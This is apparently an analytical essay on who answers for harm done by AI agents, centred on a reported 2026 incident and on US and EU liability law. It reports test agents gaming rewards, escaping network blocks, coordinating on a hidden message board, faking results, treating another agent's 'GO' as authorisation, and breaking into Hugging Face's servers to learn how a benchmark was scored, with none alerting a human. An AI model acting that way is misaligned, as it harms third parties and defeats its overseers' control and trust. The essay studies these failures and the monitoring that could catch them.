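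About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords to its internal systems and downloaded four private collections of its code. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

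### What people at OpenAI decided

The main model behind the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe how this sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and got the reward. Another had to make a post on a practice social media site show a certain time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer running the site, changed the time and got its reward too. Such behaviour became more common as the training went on.

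Nobody at OpenAI decided to reward break-ins, but its staff ran training on such a large scale that they could not make sure every task was solvable in the intended way. OpenAI is now adding checks on how an agent completed a task, and rewards for stopping when a task is impossible.

On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents on an internal server, which OpenAI had provided so that agents could install software. Other agents also left notes there, using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet, although OpenAI had blocked their access. A team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

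On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says responders traced it to agents that were using a server as a message board and a route into the network during a hacking test called ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server. Security staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' passwords, blocked the routes the agents had used and set up a clean replacement, which also erased the messages. OpenAI says the leaders of the response still did not realise that the message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered. They resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board. The main model had trained while the first board was in use, so cleaning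 the server probably did not remove its habit of looking for one.

The test encouraged the agents to look for ways around it. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR reports that the test's creators thought 30 to 40% of the tasks might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. OpenAI also ran some agents for far longer than its customers can, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board.

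OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, which was reasonable because a company can't measure how well a model hacks if a filter stops it from trying. But it had also left out its products' usual instructions to stay within bounds, and it did not run the monitors that read agents' written reasoning. Those choices are harder to defend, because checking what an agent is doing doesn't make it worse at a task. OpenAI found afterwards that its usual instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems outside the task. It also says its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it has improved its monitoring since the attack, with the benefit of hindsight.

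### The attack and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' passwords exposed on the public internet and shared them on the message board. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more joined within hours. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

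When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were involved. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. Meanwhile, agents had resumed attacking OpenAI's own network. An alarm there on 19 July led staff to investigate, and a day later they connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in. They shut down the test, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI could still stop these agents once it knew about them, but a more capable system might be harder to stop.

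### Why the agents joined in

METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first statement that the models were trying to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the new message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct hidden text for any task without solving it. But some had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the text.

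The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had got the text, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had.

The investigators had an AI system sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or get access to it | 97 |
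| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain passwords or computers that all the agents could use | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The agents' instructions limited them to one flaw in one practice program, and METR saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Some wrote that it was not, including one that noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. A third hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation, although no person had given any.

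A few agents held back. One described the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would manipulate a real person. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. It found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

In the terms Shah and colleagues use, this was misalignment and not a mistake, because the agents attacked Hugging Face after writing that the attack was unauthorised. It does not follow that the agents deserve blame. Sparrow would ask whether anyone could meaningfully punish them, and Margaryan would deny that they can reflect on their conduct as a responsible person can. The agents' written plans and doubts matter more for judging OpenAI, because they were in plain English and OpenAI already had monitors that could read them.

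### What the investigators could not examine

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could not read it all, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. This is an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had, and thought its summaries might be too charitable to the attackers.

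Other findings are uncertain too. The investigators searched samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether agents recognised that they were doing something unintended. About 7% of all transcripts contained results that agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were small and easy to spot. The investigators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

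The narrow scope of the investigation is a bigger problem for anyone trying to assign blame. OpenAI chose the dates, and nearly everything the researchers read came from 7 July or later. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards, the training that produced the behaviour and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about the report.

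METR and Redwood provide good evidence about the agents, but the public knows about the human decisions mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI's account is more credible because the company has admitted embarrassing facts, such as the June advice not to stop the test. But outsiders can't tell whether the staff on call that day had heard about the signs in May, or whether anyone argued against restarting in July.

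### What nobody ordered and what OpenAI could expect

OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, calls it the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes both statements. Both can be true, because people may not have intended a harm that they should have expected.

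Suppose a woman keeps several large dogs behind a fence. They get out in May and again in June, and each time she mends the gap. In July they dig under the fence and kill a neighbour's sheep. She did not set them on the sheep and may not have known they could dig, but she could have expected them to get out again and hurt something.

OpenAI was in a similar position by 7 July. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet, use a message board and take over a server. They could not have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face, or that a mistake about scoring would be the reason. But they could have foreseen the kind of harm, because these agents had been told to hack, had strong hacking skills and had already got past the barriers around them. OpenAI's sentence about undirected actions applies to agents "without proper safeguards", and people decide which safeguards to use.

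One objection is that all this is clear only in hindsight. The agents used flaws that the maker of the server's software did not know about. Before the restart, security staff repaired the server and blocked other routes, so they did more than the woman, who patched one gap. The attack also surprised Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who said it felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

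The objection is a fair defence of the staff who judged a single alarm in June, but a weaker defence of the restart. Delangue had not seen OpenAI's records from May and June, but people at OpenAI had. OpenAI itself says, with hindsight, that it should have responded sooner to some early signals and that weaknesses in how it handled them contributed to the incident. Apparently, not all the warnings reached the leaders who handled the July outage. That may partly excuse those leaders, but it does not excuse the company, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by keeping its teams from talking to each other.

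Bonta's claim about culture goes further than saying the harm was foreseeable, and it is harder to prove. Careful people can misjudge an alarm, and the quick restart in July could have been an honest mistake. To show that OpenAI's culture was to blame, the state would need evidence that, for example, managers understood the danger and carried on to save time.

The absence of intent matters most in criminal law. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* cites the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who pointed out that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly. If no employee knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face, prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone with breaking in. A civil case does not have to depend on proof that someone knew.

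### California's lawsuit

In August, 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta sent the company a subpoena in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

One of the suit's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without permission and misled the public about how safely it tests its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. If that promise covered tests like this one,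 the missing monitors would be strong evidence for the state.

The other claim is public nuisance, a doctrine that governments have long used against hazards such as factory smoke. The harm or danger has to affect a community or a considerable number of people. A break-in at one company might not be enough, which is probably why the complaint covers many more incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. What OpenAI knew may also matter. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous.

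Bonta says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. According to the complaint, these are cases in which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). They are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. In July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company has made only 27 of the incidents public (TecnoAndroid, *OpenAI, la California fa causa*). It also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

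California wants the court to order safer practices, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay a penalty of up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently. But an order for safer practices would probably matter more than the penalties. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, such an order could require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments.

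Both claims are still allegations. In late November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court had ruled on either claim by then.

### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked with the attorney general's office.

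Other companies have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. One of the models uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real computer systems downloaded and ran it. Meta has also admitted that its AI systems went out of control, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

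These disclosures help OpenAI, because the mistake is weaker evidence of an unusually reckless culture if careful competitors made it too. It might also be unfair to sue one company partly because it published more than the others. If a state punishes candour, other developers may disclose less, although California's complaint is that OpenAI has disclosed too little.

But labs can foresee a problem they all know about, so Pusateri's reply weakens any defence that such attacks are too strange to anticipate. How much it weakens that defence for the July attack depends on what the labs knew beforehand, since ITPro reports that Anthropic and Meta made their admissions after OpenAI's.

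A common practice can still be unreasonable. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges they had lost in a storm off the American coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tugs had no radio at the time, but the court reasoned that radios were cheap and that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. OpenAI's position is worse than the tug owner's in one respect, because OpenAI already used monitors on many of its other agents.

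### What remains of the tool view

The claim that a human always causes the harm is true of this attack, but only in a weak sense. People trained the model, set up the test and restarted it, and the attack would not have happened without them. But they caused it in roughly the same way that the woman who turned on her cellar light caused the explosion. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the victims and decided what to steal, whereas here the agents chose the victim, the method and the purpose, since OpenAI had not asked them to find out how the test was scored.

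The claim that a human is always to blame is harder to defend. There is a good case for blaming people at OpenAI for restarting the tests without monitors, because the company had been warned by then. But suppose the agents had broken into Hugging Face in the middle of May, before anyone had noticed the message board. OpenAI would still have caused the harm, and it might still have owed Hugging Face an apology and compensation, as Goetze argues, but it is much less clear that anyone would have deserved blame. A responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described may therefore be real, though it should close quickly as companies learn from incidents. After July, developers can't easily claim that they did not expect their agents to leave a test.

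Even where blame is due, it can fall on the wrong people. The staff on call in June were closest to the controls, so they could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. They gave poor advice, but as far as is known they did not choose the training tasks or leave the monitors off. The people with authority over those decisions deserve more of the blame.

The attack is hardest to reconcile with the claim that rules should bind users and not developers. The precautions that might have prevented it were all part of developing the model: rewarding the model for giving up on impossible tasks, isolating it properly and monitoring it during tests. A supporter of the claim could reply that a rule for users would have bound OpenAI too, since it was the developer, deployer, user and human director. But a rule that took effect only when customers began using a model would not have applied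 to this one, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

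## Laws and contracts that decide who answers for an AI agent

In 2022 Jake Moffatt had to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said he could pay full fare and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy required him to apply before he flew. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) quotes the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

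A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected that argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including fees. The tribunal member wrote that whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot made no difference, according to California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025).

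Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if an employee had answered Moffatt, because companies are usually responsible for what their representatives tell customers. The case was also easy because Moffatt was a customer and the airline had put the chatbot on its own website to answer questions like his. It is harder to decide who should pay when an AI agent harms a stranger by doing something nobody asked for.

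### A purchasing agent breaks in

Suppose a furniture maker in California uses an AI agent to buy parts. On Friday a buyer at the firm tells the agent that 4,000 hinges must arrive by Tuesday, but the hinge supplier has no free delivery slot before then. The agent finds a supplier employee's password in a file on the public internet, logs in to the supplier's scheduling system and moves the firm's order to the front. It also scrambles the records of other orders. The supplier spends $60,000 restoring them and compensating its customers.

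Nobody told the agent to break in, but the developer knew from its own tests that the agent sometimes used passwords it hadn't been given, and sold it anyway. The firm had switched off a setting that made the agent ask before logging in to a new system, because the questions slowed it down.

The supplier can't sue the agent, which is not a legal person and has no money, so it will probably sue the firm and the developer for negligence. As the California Legislature's *AB 316* explains, the supplier must then prove that they owed it a duty of care, that they breached that duty, and that the breach caused its loss.

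### What AB 316 forbids

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule covers the developer of an AI agent, any company that customised it, and the firm that uses it. The firm cannot use this defence even if it had little idea how the model worked, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

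Other defences survive.

| What a defendant might argue | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to break in by itself, so we are not liable | No |
| The supplier's records were already scrambled when the agent logged in | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have expected a purchasing agent to use a stranger's password | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The other defendant, or the supplier itself, was at fault | Yes, as evidence about comparative fault |

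AB 316 does not create strict liability, so a developer that could not have foreseen the break-in can still win. It also does not close the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because he argued that people lack control and foresight, not that the machine is to blame.

A lawyer can even turn the forbidden argument into a permitted one by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. But this is riskier for the defendant, because the supplier can ask for the developer's test results, which here would defeat the defence.

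Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and by 2026 any developer could have predicted that an agent with a deadline might exceed its authority. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that foreseeing the kind of failure can establish a duty of care, but points out that a court needs more than that to divide the fault among several parties.

Suppose a jury assigned 50% of the fault to the developer, 40% to the firm and 10% to the supplier for leaving the password exposed. The supplier would get $54,000. In California it could collect the full amount from either defendant, which could then pursue the other for its share. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed only its own share. Even in cases without AI, California courts seldom compensate strangers to the defendant for purely financial losses caused by negligence, so the supplier would emphasise the damage to its records.

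AB 316 may not change many outcomes. The Senate committee's analysis found no case in which a defendant had escaped liability by blaming the AI, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. The bill's main opponents, TechNet (a technology trade group) and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted its aim but feared it would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

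### Hacking laws and the missing intent

If an employee of the firm had used the password, prosecutors could have charged that employee under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Victims can also sue under the act if they lose at least $5,000. But the access must be intentional, and the Justice Department tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The buyer and the developer knew nothing about the supplier's password.

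Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack would make them read like a criminal confession. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) asked lawyers whether current law could cover such cases. Leonard Bailey, former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon, thought that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know, and that after several incidents, another one is at least "knowing".

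Kajunju's argument works well for negligence and perhaps for recklessness, but less well for intent. A company that runs a million agents may be nearly certain that one will break in somewhere, but a carmaker is just as certain that people will die in its cars, and courts do not treat those deaths as intentional. Ohm's comparison has a similar weakness, because replacing the agent with an employee adds a person who meant to break in.

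Law firms cited by The Indian Express said no court had decided how to establish intent when a program rather than a person caused the intrusion. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's own computer-fraud law, which also focuses on knowing conduct, and under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, an appeals court decided the related question of who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued under the CFAA because the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. In March a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts.

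On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted that order. The judges wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity.

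How the assistant works mattered to the ruling. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the result might have been different if they had, or if Perplexity had exercised more control over the assistant. The judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for negligence.

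EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the case, welcomed the ruling because large companies often use the CFAA against small ones that make useful software. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But the law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, raised the possibility that Amazon might try to sue those users if they are the ones who access the site.

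The ruling makes the CFAA even less useful to the hinge supplier. If the agent ran on the firm's computers, the firm accessed the supplier's system, and if it ran on the developer's servers, the developer may have. Neither intended to, whereas Perplexity's users wanted the assistant to visit Amazon. Treating the agent as a tool in this case means that nobody broke the hacking law, even though the supplier was hacked.

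*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives another example of the same problem. A user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system sends out other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say it made a general-purpose tool, so the system's independence protects them both. Negligence law is better suited to such cases because people can be liable for carelessness even if they didn't intend the harm.

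### When a user's crime breaks the link

Now suppose the buyer wanted the agent to break in, and got it to do so by claiming that the supplier had hired the firm to test its security. The buyer is clearly to blame. The developer could argue that this crime was a superseding cause, a later act so independent of the developer's conduct that it ends the developer's legal responsibility for the result. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, speakers at a Washington panel in October 2026 said liability may be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong.

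A person or company can be liable for harm even when someone else's wrongdoing directly caused it. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him at up to 80 miles per hour and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The station argued that the teenagers were responsible. In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, because reckless driving was the danger the contest created.

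American courts often apply similar reasoning to crimes. A defendant who skipped a precaution can't use a crime as an excuse if the risk of that crime is what made the precaution necessary. A developer whose agent resisted most such lies, and who fixed weaknesses as it found them, would have a good argument that the buyer broke the causal link. That argument would be poor if the developer had known for a year that anyone could fool agents by claiming to be testing security, as the GTG-1002 hackers did with Claude.

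Whether a user's act counts as a superseding cause therefore depends largely on whether it was foreseeable. xAI's claim that users determine what Grok produces could succeed if the plaintiff's abuser found an ingenious new trick, but not if the abuser simply typed a request.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to deal with the problem of intent. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes separate tests for the companies that run agents and those that develop them:

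- An operator would be liable under the CFAA if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either of them. Murphy said the heads of large AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or face prison.

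In the hinge case, the developer could be held liable because it knew about the stray passwords and had let customers switch off the main safeguard. The firm's position is less clear, because recklessness is a state of mind, and a court would have to decide whether the agent's or the firm's counts. Hawley avoided this difficulty by describing the rule as one against users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. On that reading, switching off the approval setting might be enough to make the firm liable.

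Nearly every developer of a leading model has reason to know that the model can hack, so the developer's liability would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable. This is close to the ordinary negligence test, but the penalty could include prison. It seems harsh to imprison an engineer for a careless mistake, and much less harsh to imprison an executive who read the test results and sold the agent anyway, but the bill's "reason to know" standard could cover both. The bill would also put publishers of open-weight models in a difficult position, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they download.

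The bill was still pending on 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). President Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stressed competition with China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House the day before the hearing, and that Trump called them "morally binding". A moral commitment would not give the hinge supplier a legal right to collect $60,000.

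Ohm urged Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable. Under a simple version of that rule, the developer would owe the supplier the whole $60,000, whether or not it could have foreseen the loss. This would close the financial part of the responsibility gap, though it would not make anyone deserve blame. The developer would also pay for the firm's decision to switch off the approval setting, and would presumably raise its prices even for customers who had left it on.

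### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union has had a form of strict liability for defective products since 1985. A new directive expressly extends it to software, and therefore to AI systems. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

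This would not help the hinge supplier, because only human beings can claim. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, except property used exclusively for work and data used professionally. If the scrambled records led the supplier to send a family the wrong brackets for a bunk bed, and the bed collapsed on their son, he could claim against the agent's developer. His lawyers would have trouble tracing the accident to the agent, but the directive lets judges order the developer to disclose evidence. Judges can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

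In several ways the directive is tougher on developers than AB 316:

- If a defect and another person's act together caused the damage, the developer still owes the victim the full amount. A malicious user therefore would not reduce its liability, though the victim must still show that the product was defective.
- A developer generally can't escape by showing that the defect appeared after the sale, if it came from an update or from learning that the developer still controlled.
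- The developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

A developer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence resembles Matthias's argument. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The directive does not cover carelessness that involves no defective product, such as a firm giving an ordinary agent too many passwords. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. American law is less settled. Courts have let some product claims against chatbot companies go forward, and Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation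 Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Senator Hawley's office).

### Contracts that pass the cost to the customer

Companies can also decide by contract which of them bears a loss. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Milder terms are common. Every major provider disclaims any guarantee of accuracy, and providers typically limit damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to the trade publication Reworked. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for everything they enter and all actions they have Claude take.

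The hinge supplier never signed those terms, so they can't stop it from suing the developer, but they can limit what the furniture maker recovers from the developer. If the supplier collects its $54,000 from the furniture maker alone, the furniture maker will try to recover the developer's $30,000 share. With a cap at 12 months' fees, and fees of $1,000 a month, it could get at most $12,000. Under the "solely responsible" wording, it might get nothing if a court enforced the wording. The furniture maker would then bear nearly all of the cost, although the developer was more at fault and was the only one that knew about the tests.

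Such terms are arguably reasonable, because the customer decides what an agent may do and which systems it can reach, and a provider charging $1,000 a month can't insure every transaction its customers make. This argument is strongest for losses that depend on the customer's choices. It is a poor reason to make the customer pay for a fault that the provider found and did not disclose.

Customers can also be bound by agreements that their agents made. Yao recounts that Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Most US states have a law under which an agent's deal can bind its user even if no person reviewed it. But the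 same law lets customers reverse some mistaken transactions if they had no chance to correct the mistake, and a contract cannot take that right away, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025).

A firm that has to pay for what its AI agent did may look for an employee to blame. Suppose the furniture maker's personnel software recommended dismissing the buyer who had ordered the hinges. California's SB 947, a bill that covers such cases, would require a person to corroborate an automated system's output before an employer uses it to dismiss someone. A manager who checked would find that the buyer had asked only for hinges, and that somebody else had switched off the approval setting.

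The requirement would do little good if the manager had 50 such cases a day and no authority to disagree with the software. The manager would then be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Companies that sell such software may also be liable, along with employers. Dickinson Wright cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling hiring software had acted as the employers' agent.

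### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

In a 2023 Business Standard article, *Who should be held liable for AI's harms?*, George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen argues against making developers pay for most harm done with AI. He says liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If robbers plan a bank raid by email, the email company is not that party, and nobody makes it pay. Cowen thinks AI models are similar. They have many good uses, courts often can't tell which information is harmful, and full liability for every answer would probably bankrupt the companies.

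Cowen allows for exceptions. He thinks a zoo that leaves the lion's cage unlocked should pay, because locking it is easy. He also accepts that shared liability might make sense if developers had a simple way to prevent some kinds of harm.

Cowen was writing about chatbots that give people information. For agents that act on their own, his exceptions may matter more than his rule. The usual instructions that OpenAI left out of its test before the Hugging Face attack seem a lot like a lock on the cage. A developer can also make one change that protects everybody. Suppose it would cost the hinge agent's developer $1 million a year to stop the agent from using passwords nobody had given it, while each of its 20,000 customers would have to spend $1,000 a year to watch for the problem. The developer could prevent the harm for a twentieth of what the customers would spend in total, so by Cowen's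 test the developer should pay the supplier.

The test gives a different result for the approval setting, which the firm could easily have left on. Under the test, the supplier might even have to bear its own loss, since changing an exposed password takes a minute. Many people would find that unfair, just as they would not blame a burglary on a family who could have bought a better lock. If someone could easily have prevented a harm, that is a good reason to give them a legal duty to prevent it, but it does not show who did wrong. Cowen calls the approach a rough guide.

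### Attributing intent without making the AI a person

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, propose a solution to the problem of intent. They argue that courts have never been able to look inside a defendant's mind. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it even to corporations, which have no minds. A court could therefore treat an AI agent's act as intentional and attribute it to a person or company, without giving the agent rights or making it a defendant. "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target," they write, in a passage quoted by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq.

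They suggest that courts consider five factors:

1. How far the system went beyond what a human had directed.
2. Whether it kept pursuing its goal past obstacles.
3. Whether its makers designed it to win users' trust or emotional engagement.
4. Whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
5. Whether it worked in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable people.

The hinge agent got past a full schedule and a login page to do something nobody had directed. A court might therefore treat the break-in as intentional, which could revive the supplier's claim under the hacking laws. These factors measure how purposeful the agent's conduct was, but to decide whether the developer or the firm should pay, the court would still have to examine what each knew and controlled.

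The comparison with corporations is also limited, because when a court attributes intent to a company, an employee usually had that intent. In the hinge case, no human did. Attributing intent is acceptable when the only result is that a company compensates its victim, but nobody should go to prison unless they knew more than the buyer or an ordinary engineer did in this case.

### Following the choices that people made

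Martin Hilbert, who studies communication at the University of California, Davis, proposes going through an AI system's history one human choice at a time. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes five layers of choices. The objective, meaning what the system learns to aim for, comes first. In the hinge case they might look like this:

| Layer | The choice | Who made it |
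|---|---|---|
| Objective | To reward the agent for on-time deliveries | Developer |
| Training | To leave the password habit uncorrected | Developer |
| Deployment | To switch off the approval setting | Firm |
| User's instructions | To ask for hinges by Tuesday | Buyer |
| Care after deployment | To leave the agent's logins unchecked | Developer and firm |

At each layer, Hilbert would have a court ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide the responsibility. The buyer would pay nothing, because asking for hinges by Tuesday was reasonable. The developer and the firm would share the cost. Hilbert does not claim his method produces exact percentages, so a jury would still have to judge each party's share. Finding a human choice at every layer also does not show that someone was at fault, since each choice might have been reasonable.

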